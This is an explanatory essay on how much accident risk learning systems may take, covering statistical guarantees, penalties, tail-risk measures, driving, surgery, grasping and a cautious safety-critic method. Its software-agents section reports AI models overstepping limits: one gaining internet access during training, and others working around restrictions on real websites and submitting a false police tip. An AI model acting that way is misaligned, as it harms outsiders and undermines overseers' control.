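Achieving a low ω takes far fewer episodes than achieving a low χ. By the calculation behind the rule of three, showing that the accident rate is below χ = 3% takes 99 accident-free episodes with ω = 0.05, and 454 with ω at one in a million. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million accident-free episodes, even with ω = 0.05.

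The strength of a guarantee also depends on how much of the training it covers. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the limit on average cost holds for all episodes at once with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where the designers choose δ. A guarantee that covered each policy update separately would be far weaker. With 100 updates and an independent 5% chance of exceeding the limit at each, the chance that the limit held throughout would be 0.6%.

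### Choosing a rate or choosing a fine

Designers can also reduce accidents by penalizing them in the reward, which doesn't require choosing χ. OpenAI's benchmark announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), argues against this with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designers fix the fine before training and the pay is high enough, the car does best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. OpenAI instead proposes choosing an acceptable collision rate first, then raising the fine until the car meets it.

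The adjustable fine is called a *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ. After each batch of episodes, a typical method changes it by

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured accident rate − χ)

and never lets it fall below zero. The learner meanwhile maximises its reward minus λ for each accident.

Suppose a slow push earns 5 points and topples the block 1% of the time, while a fast push earns 6 points and topples it 6% of the time. With a fixed fine of 10 points for each topple, the arm still pushes fast and has twice as many accidents as a 3% limit allows. The slow push is better only if the fine is above 20, and the designers can't calculate that in advance because the arm has to learn the reward and accident rate of each push during training.

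An adjustable fine that starts at 10, with a step size of 100, rises by 3 points per update while the arm pushes fast. After four updates it reaches 22 and the arm switches to slow pushes. The accident rate is now below the limit, so the fine falls until the fast push scores higher again, and from then on it hovers around 20. The arm then uses the fast push about 40% of the time, which gives an average accident rate of 3%. If the bonus for fast pushes later doubles from 1 point to 2, the fine automatically rises to about 40. A fixed fine of 25, which was high enough to prevent fast pushes before, would then be too low.

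Setting this limit still involves a trade-off, although OpenAI describes it as picking outcomes instead of trade-offs. By choosing 3%, the designers have in effect treated a toppled block as a loss of 20 points, whether or not they would have agreed to that figure. If standing the block up again takes only 2 points' worth of somebody's time, the limit is too strict, and a fixed penalty of 2 points would have been better. When we know how many points the whole harm of an accident is worth, a penalty seems right to me.

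Most accidents that people worry about have no clear price in money, so a limit on the accident rate is easier to discuss and check than a penalty for each accident. Designers can still look at the penalty per accident that the method calculates to meet the limit, and reconsider the limit if that penalty seems absurd.

A more serious weakness is that the fine goes up only after the accident rate has been too high. During its first four updates, the arm in the example toppled 6% of blocks. An adjustable fine mainly delivers safety towards the end of training, whereas Ray and colleagues present constraints as a way to stay safe throughout. In their benchmark, the fine did keep final policies much closer to the limit than a more elaborate method did. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of safety during training, the average cost over the whole run, can hide periods when the accident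 rate was too high. A run whose accident rate swings widely can have the same average as a steady one, and a long run can dilute a bad start.

### When some episodes are much worse than others

For the block, the average cost per episode fully describes the risk, because the cost is always 0 or 1. When episodes can differ in how much harm they do, two policies with the same average cost can carry very different risks. *SteinGate* (2026) points out that a limit on the average lets a policy offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs.

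*Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) gives a small example in which each episode has two steps. At each step the learner can move, which earns 1 point of reward and incurs 1 point of cost, or stay, which does neither. The limit on the expected cost is 1.8. The best policy under this limit moves 90% of the time at each step, so its average cost is exactly 1.8. But it moves twice in 81% of episodes, and each of those episodes has a cost of 2, which exceeds the limit.

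A *chance constraint* deals with this directly by limiting the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold. It is harder to work with than an average. According to *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), one reason is that small errors in the learner's model can move a lot of probability across the threshold. If each move in Yang's example really cost 0.89 instead of 1, two moves would cost 1.78, and the share of episodes over 1.8 would drop from 81% to zero, while the average cost would fall by only 11%. A chance constraint also doesn't account for how far an episode exceeds the threshold, so a cost of 2 counts the same as a cost of 2,000.

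*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, does take the size of the excess into account. It is the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 10%. The designers choose this fraction, α. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average over all episodes, and smaller values make the learner more cautious. With α = 0.1 and the same limit of 1.8, the best policy in the example always moves once but moves a second time in only 8% of episodes. The worst 10% of episodes then have an average cost of 1.8. The average reward falls from 1.8 to 1.08, a 40% drop.

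Yang argues that lowering the limit on the average is not a reliable way to get the same protection, because designers have no simple way of knowing how far to lower it and the worst episodes may remain very costly even under a tiny limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, add that standard evaluations report only the average cost, which cannot reveal that a policy's worst episodes are very costly. Tetteh and Fleming check the worst 10% of episodes separately.

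However, CVaR adds nothing to a limit on accident probability when an accident ends the episode. If 3% of episodes end with a toppled block, the worst 10% include all of them, and the average cost of that 10% is 0.3, counting each accident as 1. Limiting this average to 0.3 is the same as limiting the accident probability to 0.03. Tail measures help only if designers record how bad each accident was or let an episode contain several accidents.

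### Who bears the risk, and how bad it is

An average over episodes is also an average over the people and places involved. Suppose the arm works on many customers' tables, and 10% of them have a rubber mat. It topples 1% of blocks on plain tables and 21% on tables with mats. The overall rate is 3%, so the policy meets its limit, but the rate for customers with mats is seven times that limit.

Severity can disappear in the same way, since χ counts a toppled block and an injured person as one accident each. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, build severity into the limit for a robot arm:

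probability of a safety violation × maximum damage it could do ≤ damage limit

The method assumes that the maximum damage is proportional to the torque (turning force) that the arm's motors may apply. The arm starts with so little torque that it would meet the damage limit even if it violated the safety rule every time. After each batch of attempts, the method estimates how high the violation rate could be in the next batch and sets the torque to stay within the damage limit. With a limit of 0.3, in units where damage equals torque, an arm that might fail 10% of the time may use a torque of 3, and one that might fail 3% of the time may use 10. An arm that often violates the safety rule can therefore keep practising at low torque.

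But this is still an average. A 30% chance of 1 unit of damage and a 0.3% chance of 100 units both average 0.3 units, and many people would consider the second much worse.

Regulators of rocket launches face the same difficulty, and they use several limits at once. The US rule, *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), limits the expected number of casualties among the general public to one in 10,000 per launch. This limit alone would allow a launch to put the whole risk on one person living under the flight path, so a second limits the risk to each member of the public to one in a million. A launch that uses the full allowance must therefore spread the risk over at least 100 people. The limits for staff at neighbouring sites are twice as high for the group and ten times as high for each person.

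A limit on the expected number of casualties would also allow a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster with 100 casualties, so the rule separately requires protection against rare but severe failures. One way to comply is to show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. Another is to be able to abort the flight.

Designers of a learner can copy this approach, because a constrained Markov decision process can have any number of constraints, each with its own limit. They could set one limit for toppled blocks and a much lower one for contact with a person, or separate limits for tables with and without mats. The objection therefore applies only to relying on a single average.

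Separate limits require more evidence. By the rule of three, showing that the accident rate is below 3% on tables with mats takes about 100 episodes on those tables without an accident. If only one table in ten has a mat, the arm needs about 1,000 episodes in total to collect them. Showing the same for each of 50 customers would take about 5,000 episodes.

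## How much risk to allow in driving, surgery, grasping and software

A limit of 3% per episode can make sense for a toppled block because somebody can stand it up again. Suppose a laboratory plans 1,000 episodes, each toppled block costs a technician two minutes, and the laboratory will spend at most an hour of the technician's time on the whole run. It can then afford 30 toppled blocks, or 3% of episodes. In general,

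accident limit = total harm the designers will accept ÷ (number of episodes × harm per accident)

If a person can step in before the harm happens, the learner can be allowed to make more mistakes. For example, if a technician catches half of the blocks that a policy tips, the policy can tip 6% of the blocks while only 3% fall.

The formula doesn't account for who is harmed or whether they agreed to the risk. The technician took a job that includes picking up blocks, while a pedestrian hasn't agreed to any risk. Designers can set a lower limit for outsiders, much as the US launch rules set a lower limit for the public than for staff at neighbouring sites. They can also keep the learner away from outsiders.

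### Driving

Human drivers are the usual benchmark for automated ones. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, estimates that 36,640 people died that year, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. If an episode is a ten-mile trip, a learner that matches this rate is involved in a death about once in nine million episodes. This limit is about 270,000 times stricter than the one for the block.

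The limit depends heavily on which events count as accidents. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, gives US rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. That is one reported injury in about 130,000 ten-mile trips and one reported crash in about 53,000. Correcting for crashes that are never reported to the police doubles the crash rate to 382. Designers who want the car to be exactly as safe as a human driver would therefore set a limit about 170 times higher if they count every reported crash than if they count only deaths.

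The risk to allow also depends on which drivers the car has to match. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A car that matched the national average would be more than twice as dangerous as the average driver in Rhode Island.

Several proposals set targets much stricter than parity. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) starts from one death per million hours of human driving and assumes that society will want a thousandfold improvement, to one per billion hours. At 30 miles per hour, the starting figure equals 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles, three times NHTSA's rate for the United States, so the target is about 330 times better than today's US drivers.

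*Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) bases its safety target on commercial aviation, which had 2.5 deaths per ten billion miles between 2010 and 2015. It rounds this down to two fatal crashes per ten billion vehicle miles, then divides the allowance among the parts of the car. It also cites an aviation convention that one dangerous incident in ten is fatal. On that assumption, the car may have a dangerous incident ten times as often as a fatal crash, or once in 500 million miles. If only one incident in 100 were fatal, the same target would allow one every 50 million miles.

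The table converts these figures to a common unit, assuming a speed of 30 miles per hour where the original figure is per hour. The last column gives the distance a car would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. The second row comes from *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021), which estimates that human drivers have at most one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres.

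| Benchmark or target | Deaths or fatal crashes per 100 million miles | Miles without a death needed |
|---|---|---|
| US drivers, 2025 | 1.10 | 270 million |
| Human drivers, one per 250 million km | 0.64 | 470 million |
| Target based on aviation | 0.02 | 15 billion |
| Target of one per billion hours | 0.003 | 90 billion |

*On a Formal Model* gives about 30 billion miles for the last row, because it uses the inverse of the target rate without the factor of three that 95% confidence requires.

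There is a good argument against waiting for driverless cars to meet the strictest safety targets. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, cites RAND modelling in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. For example, cars with half the human death rate would save about 18,000 lives a year if they did all US driving, so waiting ten years for something better would mean about 180,000 more deaths.

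This argument adds up lives saved and lost without regard to whose they are. The people a new car kills may not be the ones who would have died otherwise, and they may not have chosen to take part. Surveys suggest that the public wants self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of the respondents in one study would accept self-driving cars with a crash rate below 5 in 10 million "per population". A rate per person can't be compared with a rate per mile unless we know how far people travel.

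He and his colleagues want developers to prove that the remaining risk is below a stated threshold and then to lower the threshold step by step. They think systems this complex can't be proven safe in every possible situation. In response to draft EU approval rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argued that regulators should set acceptable safety levels and manufacturers should show that they meet them. This seems right, since a manufacturer gains from a looser limit while other road users bear much of the risk.

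### Showing that a car meets its limit

Kalra and Paddock's best-known result is that a driverless fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below the human one. The calculation is the exact form of the rule of three. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death and C is the confidence required, then

miles needed = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

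With C = 0.95 and R = 0.9999999891, this gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a benchmark, would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

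Measuring the rate of common events takes much less driving. About four million miles without an injury would show that a car injures people less often than human drivers do, based on reported injuries.

Safety researcher Peter Ladkin (2025) complains in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the report ignores two aerospace papers published almost 25 years earlier. Phil Koopman, another safety researcher quoted in the post, calls the report dated and says that later work has explored the limits of such calculations. One of these limits, which also applies to the rule of three, is that each software update can change the death rate.

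Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously from 2009 to 2015. By June 2026, its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. Waymo still does not report a separate comparison for deaths, because the distance is too short for a statistically significant result. At the US average rate, driving that far would result in about three deaths. Even if Waymo had no deaths, it could only just show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below that average. If it had one, the evidence would be weaker, because a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 20% chance of one death or none.

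The evidence on injuries is much stronger:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes where average human drivers would have had 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Waymo collects and publishes these figures itself, but its crash data come from reports it must file with the regulator. Other researchers can download the data.

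Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for where in each city its cars drive. This matters because the benchmark for serious injuries is 0.39 in San Francisco and only 0.10 in Phoenix. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Because the comparison pools many software versions, it is a better measure of Waymo's overall record than of the current version's safety.

Waymo's cars also had fewer crashes that injured people who never chose to ride in a driverless car. They had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 for average human drivers over the same distance, and 9 that injured a cyclist, compared with 65. Injury crashes from front-to-rear collisions between vehicles fell less, by 48%. Checking only an overall limit on risk would miss these differences.

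Even so, injuries can't fully substitute for deaths as a measure of safety. A car that avoided nearly all ordinary crashes but had a rare fault at high speed could have an excellent injury record and a poor fatality record. Testing the components separately isn't a cheap alternative either. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* estimates that testing a car's perception frame by frame would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros. That minimum is for a car ten times safer than a human driver, and several of its inputs are rough assumptions.

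### Limits while a car is learning

These benchmarks apply to a finished car, and a car that is still learning makes more mistakes. Kalra and Paddock note that developers almost always test with a trained operator who can take over. Suppose a half-trained car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and one in 100 of these mistakes is fatal if the operator doesn't correct it. The car would match the human death rate only if the operator missed no more than about one mistake in 900. If the operator missed one in 100, the car would be about nine times as deadly as a human driver.

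Regulators can also limit how much a new system drives. When the European Union opened its market to driverless vehicles in 2022, it allowed manufacturers to register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. If each of 1,500 cars drove 50,000 miles a year at the US death rate, we would expect about 0.8 deaths a year. If the cars were ten times as dangerous, we would expect eight. A cap on the number of cars therefore limits the total harm even when nobody knows the accident rate, but it doesn't reduce the risk that each car poses to people nearby.

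In simulation, where nobody gets hurt, researchers often choose limits for technical reasons. In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compare learning methods on simulated driving. They aim for no violations, on the grounds that any unacceptable behaviour by a self-driving car leads to catastrophe. Yet they set the cost limit to 0.02 for one method and 0.1 for the others. They also let episodes continue after a collision, because ending them made it too hard for the car to learn to drive. Numbers like these are settings that make the algorithms work, not estimates of what is acceptable on a road.

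A fixed limit for each action has another weakness, which is that a gap that is safe on an empty road may be dangerous in heavy traffic. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tests a limit that tightens with the traffic. The car starts each episode with a budget of cost, which it spends mainly by getting too close to other vehicles. At each step it may take an action only if

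predicted cost of the action ≤ (remaining budget ÷ remaining steps) × traffic factor

The traffic factor is at most 1 and falls when traffic becomes denser or changes suddenly. If the proposed action exceeds the limit, the controller replaces it with a safer one.

With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the car may initially use 0.1 per step. If it has used 6 by the halfway point, the limit drops to 0.08, and a traffic factor of 0.5 halves that to 0.04. But a car that has used nothing by step 90 may use 1 per step, ten times the initial limit, even though a collision at the end of a trip is no less harmful than one at the beginning.

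Tomashevskiy tried this on four simulated tasks: merging, highway driving, crossing an intersection and following a racetrack. The average collision rate fell from 8.22% to 0.69%. However, the comparison was with a car that had no safety filter, rather than one with a fixed limit, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from adapting to traffic. For merging in the most changeable traffic, one of the cases where adaptation should matter most, the collision rate fell only from 2.54% to 1.98%.

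The filter also acted on a policy that had already finished training, so the experiment provides little evidence about accidents during exploration. Getting that evidence would require training the learner with the filter on and having accurate predictions of cost from the start.

### Surgery

Surgery carries far more risk per attempt than driving, and patients accept it because the alternative is often worse. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports outcomes at eight hospitals around the world. After the hospitals adopted a checklist, the share of patients who had a complication fell from 11% to 7%, and the share who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Even the lower death rate is about 70,000 times the risk of a death on a ten-mile drive.

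A surgical robot's risk limit should be based on what would happen to the same patient under a human surgeon, or without the operation. The 0.8% average would be the wrong limit because it covers emergency operations on very sick people as well as routine ones on healthy people. The checklist result also shows that the human benchmark can change, since a robot that matched surgeons before the checklist would have been clearly worse than the same surgeons afterwards.

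Surgical robots in research have mostly not learned on people, so researchers have mostly not had to decide how much risk to patients to allow during training. In *Autonomous robotic laparoscopic surgery for intestinal anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022), a robot sewed together two ends of intestine in living pigs, following a plan that a human operator had selected. In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a robot that had learned from human demonstrations carried out the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal, a sequence of 17 steps, on eight gallbladders from dead pigs. It succeeded every time without human help.

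On dead tissue, the harm per accident is close to zero, so the formula allows almost any failure rate. But eight successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 31%. Suppose human surgeons cause a particular serious injury in 0.4% of operations. The robot would need about 750 operations without that injury to show that it does better. Those operations would have to be on living patients, because dead tissue doesn't bleed or move with breathing. Imitating demonstrations avoids dangerous exploration during training, but it doesn't provide this evidence.

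### How medicine limits harm while it learns

Medicine has an established way of experimenting on people under an explicit risk limit. In a dose-finding trial, researchers give a new drug to a small number of patients to find out how much people can tolerate. In cancer treatment, a higher dose is often more effective but also more toxic. The researchers choose a tolerable probability of serious side effects, for example 33%, and look for the dose that produces it, called the maximum tolerated dose.

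The traditional procedure, known as 3+3, treats three patients at a time. If none of them has serious side effects, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose. If two or more do, the dose is too high. The rule is simple, but it uses only the results at the current dose and ignores what the researchers knew beforehand.

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998), in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, proposed a method called escalation with overdose control. The researchers start with a probability for each possible value of the maximum tolerated dose and update these probabilities as results come in. Each new patient gets the highest dose for which

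probability, given the results so far, that the dose is above the maximum tolerated dose ≤ α

A common choice for α is 25%. The 33% corresponds to the accident limit χ in guarantees for learners, and α resembles their guarantee error ω, because it is the probability that the chosen dose breaks the limit.

Suppose the maximum tolerated dose is equally likely to be 100, 200, 300 or 400 mg. A dose of 200 mg is too high only if the true maximum is 100 mg, which has a probability of 25%, so the first patient may get 200 mg. A dose of 300 mg would be too high with a probability of 50%. To update these numbers, the researchers need a model of how likely side effects are at 200 mg in each case:

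| True maximum tolerated dose | Chance of serious side effects at 200 mg |
|---|---|
| 100 mg | 55% |
| 200 mg | 33% |
| 300 mg | 20% |
| 400 mg | 12% |

If the first patient has no serious side effects, the probability that 300 mg is too high falls from 50% to 40%. After two such patients it is 32%, and after three it is just under 25%, so the fourth patient may get 300 mg. But if the first patient does have serious side effects, the probability that even 200 mg is too high rises to 46%, and the next patient gets 100 mg.

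Researchers who test drug doses in patients explore safely in much the same sense as in reinforcement learning. They start with doses they believe to be safe, and each result changes what they may try next. They assume that toxicity rises with the dose, much as cautious learning algorithms assume that similar states are about equally safe. That assumption lets the researchers learn about a 300 mg dose from patients who took 200 mg.

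A robot's designers can't just copy the 33%, though. Patients in early cancer trials have often run out of standard treatments and know they are in an experiment, and doctors can treat many of the side effects or stop the drug. Somebody who needs a routine gallbladder operation has a good alternative, a human surgeon. The trials' method would be easier to adapt than their number. For example, a surgical robot could begin with the least dangerous step of an operation and move on to the next only when the probability of exceeding the limit there is low enough. But its designers would need to know how well success at one step predicts success at another, and surgery has no obvious equivalent of the dose.

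### Grasping

Robots that learn to pick up objects can fail very often. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) used more than 800,000 grasp attempts, collected with up to 14 robot arms. If half of those attempts failed, there were more than 400,000 failures. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used more than 580,000 attempts by seven robots, and the final policy succeeded in 96% of grasps on objects that were not used in training.

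These failures were acceptable because a failed grasp usually leaves the object in the bin, where the robot can try again. They take time, but the robot learns from them, so limiting the failure rate would hinder learning. The accident limit should instead cover events such as a broken object or a damaged gripper. If a laboratory plans 800,000 attempts and is willing to replace 80 objects, the limit on breakages is one in 10,000 attempts.

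Designers of systems that handle fragile objects must decide when a grasp counts as an accident. Hsu, Huang and Ha (2021), in *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning*, trained a simulated hand to turn an egg. An attempt counts as a failure if any contact force exceeds 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-kilogram object. This limit defines what counts as crushing the egg, but the designers must also set the share of attempts in which crushing is acceptable.

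Force has the advantage that the robot can measure it before anything breaks. Hsu and colleagues let the cost rise from 0 in a safe state to 1 at failure and treat 0.5 as a warning. At that level, the hand looks up actions that got it out of similar situations before. With an adjustable penalty alone, the hand crushed 15% as many eggs during training as the worst method did, and adding the stored actions reduced this to 12%. The stored actions made a much larger difference in a task like the running example, where an arm pushes an upright block, reducing the number of toppled blocks from 29% of the worst method's total to 4%.

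The limits on risk change again when people are nearby. A robot arm above a bin of test objects can do little harm, but the same arm in a kitchen might drop a pan of boiling water on a child. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) cites the risk of damage to the surroundings as one reason why many impressive results exist only in simulation.

Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, propose a way for household robots to take this into account. They assume that some failures, such as a motor cutting out, will happen whatever the robot does. For each position, they estimate the impact of a failure as

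probability that the failure harms something × severity of the harm

and add this up over everything nearby. The robot then weighs the total against the cost of a longer or slower route.

Suppose a robot carries a bottle of hot water past a person. If it drops the bottle, the chance of scalding the person is 10% on the direct route and 1% on a wider one. With a severity of 50, the wider route reduces the impact (probability times severity) from 5 to 0.5, which justifies the detour's penalty of 2. If the bottle contains iced water with a severity of 1, the impact falls only from 0.1 to 0.01, and the robot should take the direct route.

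The method deliberately leaves out how often failures happen, so designers would have to multiply the impact by the failure rate to judge whether the overall risk is acceptable. A learner that drops one bottle in ten needs much stricter rules about people than one that drops one in a million. Designers or someone else must still decide how to compare different harms, such as how many spilled glasses of iced water are as bad as one scald. Nguyen and colleagues have tested the approach only in simulation so far.

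### Software agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating software, for example by browsing websites or running commands. Developers can often let it practise on a copy of a system. If the agent deletes every file in the copy, they can restore it in seconds, so almost any accident rate is tolerable. On a live system, the same mistake can affect people outside the experiment.

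Agents can reach live systems during training, when the developer changes the model in response to its results; during evaluation, when the developer tests the model without changing it; and during internal use, when the company's staff give it real work. Only training involves exploration in the reinforcement learning sense, but an outsider whose website the agent disrupts suffers the same harm at any of these stages.

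OpenAI (2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

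*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) covers the other two stages. Anthropic's Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

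In one of these cases, a model sent false information to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, 2026, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). The tip was marked as spam, so it did little damage. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

Both companies chose to cut off access instead of setting an acceptable accident rate. One good reason for this choice is that a company can't enforce a rate if it doesn't know about many of the accidents. A false entry in somebody else's database is easier to miss than a car crash, because it may look like any other entry. If only one accident in ten is detected, an apparent rate of one in 100,000 sessions is really one in 10,000.

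How much risk to allow also depends on the number of attempts. If a developer runs a million live sessions a month, a limit of one accident per million sessions would still allow about one accident a month. Showing that the model meets this limit would take three months without an accident, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Because many copies of one model can run at once, a single flaw can cause many accidents before anyone notices.

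There is also no obvious figure for the harm per accident. A toppled block always does about the same harm, but a software agent's mistake could range from sending a spam message to losing somebody's medical records. Designers who can't say how bad an accident might be can't calculate a rate from the formula. The people affected haven't agreed to the risk, and unlike the operator of a test car, they usually can't step in.

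Cutting off access to the real environment also hinders learning less in software than in the other fields. An agent can learn a lot from copies of websites, but a car can't learn everything about traffic without driving in it.

However, a copy of a website may lack the odd behaviour of the real one. If the agent first meets that behaviour after release, the accidents have only been postponed to a time when many more people are using the agent. Isolation can also fail, as OpenAI's pause illustrates, so developers still need to know how likely a failure is and how quickly they can stop the agent afterwards. A released agent that works on live systems can't be isolated, so it will need some limit on its accident rate too.

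| | Driving | Surgery | Grasping | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical accident | Crash, injury or death | Injury to the patient | Broken object or damaged robot | Unwanted change to a live system |
| Who bears the harm | Passengers and other road users | The patient | Mostly the laboratory; people nearby in a home | Often outsiders |
| Consent | Passengers yes, pedestrians no | Yes, from the patient | Yes, in a laboratory | Usually none from outsiders |
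| Can a person step in? | Yes, with an attentive test operator | Yes, but some injuries are immediate | Often, and attempts can be slow | Only if someone notices in time |
| Useful reference figure | 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles | 7% complications and 0.8% deaths with a checklist, across many operations | More than 800,000 real attempts in one project; 20 newtons for a simulated egg | No agreed rate |
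| Reasonable limit during learning | Human crash rates or lower, counting the operator's help | No worse than the patient's best alternative | Almost any rate of failed grasps; a low rate of breakage and a far lower one for injury | Almost any rate on copies; no live access in training |

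## Keeping a learner under the limit with a cautious accident predictor

To stay under an accident limit while its policy is still changing, a learner can train a predictor of accidents and avoid actions that look too risky. Conservative Safety Critics (CSC), a method by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, takes this approach. The only information about danger it needs is whether an accident has just happened. CSC trains its predictor to overestimate the risk, then uses the predictions to filter individual actions and to limit how the policy changes.

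### Training the predictor

A safety critic is a neural network that takes a state and an action and predicts the probability of an accident later in the episode. It learns by making its predictions consistent from one step to the next:

predicted risk now = accident now (1 or 0) + γ × predicted risk at the next step

Suppose a push leaves the block tilted at 25 degrees, and the critic already scores that situation at 0.4. The push that led there should also score about 0.4, even if the block settles back this time. Over many corrections, high scores spread from toppled blocks to the pushes that came before them.

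A critic trained only in this way tends to underestimate the risk of the actions the learner is most likely to choose. The learner looks for pushes with a high reward and a low predicted risk, so it favours pushes whose risk the critic underestimates. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this problem and adds that the error can grow, because an underestimate for one state becomes the training target for the states before it. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies such underestimates as the main reason learners break their limits during training.

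CSC counters this by adding a second term to the quantity that the critic's training minimises:

½ × squared prediction error − α × (average score of the actions the policy now proposes − average score of the actions already tried)

The added term raises the predicted risk of actions the policy now proposes and lowers the predicted risk of actions the learner has already tried. If the arm has mostly made slow pushes and its policy now proposes faster ones, the faster pushes have a high predicted risk until there are data about them. The weight α sets the strength of this effect, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues use 0.5.

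The critic overestimates risk only on average over the proposed actions, so it can still underestimate the risk of a particular push. The overestimate also shrinks when the policy proposes much the same actions as it has already tried, because the averages over proposed and tried actions then nearly cancel. CSC changes its policy in small steps, so this may happen often. That would explain why Bharadhwaj and colleagues got nearly the same performance with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5.

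### Filtering actions

Before the arm moves, it draws an action from its policy and checks the critic's score. If the score is above a threshold, the arm draws again. The threshold depends on how many accidents the learner has had recently:

threshold = (1 − γ) × (χ − accident rate in the last batch of episodes)

With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a recent accident rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The arm may take only actions with a predicted accident probability of at most one in 5,000, which is 150 times stricter than the limit of 0.03. The factor 1 − γ comes from the proof, which in effect spreads the unused allowance of 0.02 over 100 steps.

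A critic can't measure risks this small from a realistic amount of experience. Showing that a single push has a risk below 0.0002 takes about 15,000 accident-free tries, by the rule of three. Whether a push passes the filter therefore depends mostly on how the network generalises from other pushes.

If the recent accident rate is above χ, the threshold is negative, and no action can pass because no probability is below zero. At a rate of 0.05, for example, the threshold is −0.0002. This happens easily in small batches, since one toppled block in ten episodes is a rate of 0.1, more than three times the limit. The algorithm also starts by assuming a recent rate of exactly χ, so the threshold for the first batch is zero.

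To keep the arm from searching forever, Bharadhwaj and colleagues limit it to 100 draws. If no action passes, the arm takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. Their description is ambiguous about what happens when some actions pass. According to one sentence, the arm takes the first action that passes, but according to another, it draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk among those that pass. On the second reading, the threshold makes no difference, because the arm always takes the action with the lowest predicted risk of the 100.

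### Limiting each update

The measured accident rate describes the policy that the arm used in the last batch. Training then changes the policy, and a large change could make that rate irrelevant. CSC therefore caps the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the old policy and the new one. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is 0 if both policies choose every action with the same probability.

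Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the cap, δ, to 0.01, averaged over the states the learner visits. Suppose the arm's pushing speed varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1 cm per second, and that this spread stays the same. One update can then change the average speed by up to about 0.14 cm per second. When an update would exceed the cap, the algorithm shrinks it. If 20 attempts don't bring the update within the cap, the algorithm keeps the old policy.

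Within the cap, the update maximises reward minus a penalty for risk. An adjustable multiplier λ sets the size of the penalty, as in OpenAI's self-driving car example, but here λ responds to a forecast of the accident rate rather than to accidents that have already happened. The forecast is the last measured accident rate plus the change that the critic predicts from the new policy. For example, if an arm with a limit of 3% toppled 1% of blocks in the last batch, and the critic predicts that faster pushes will add three percentage points, the forecast is 4%. The penalty then rises even though the measured rate is still under the limit.

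### What the theorem guarantees

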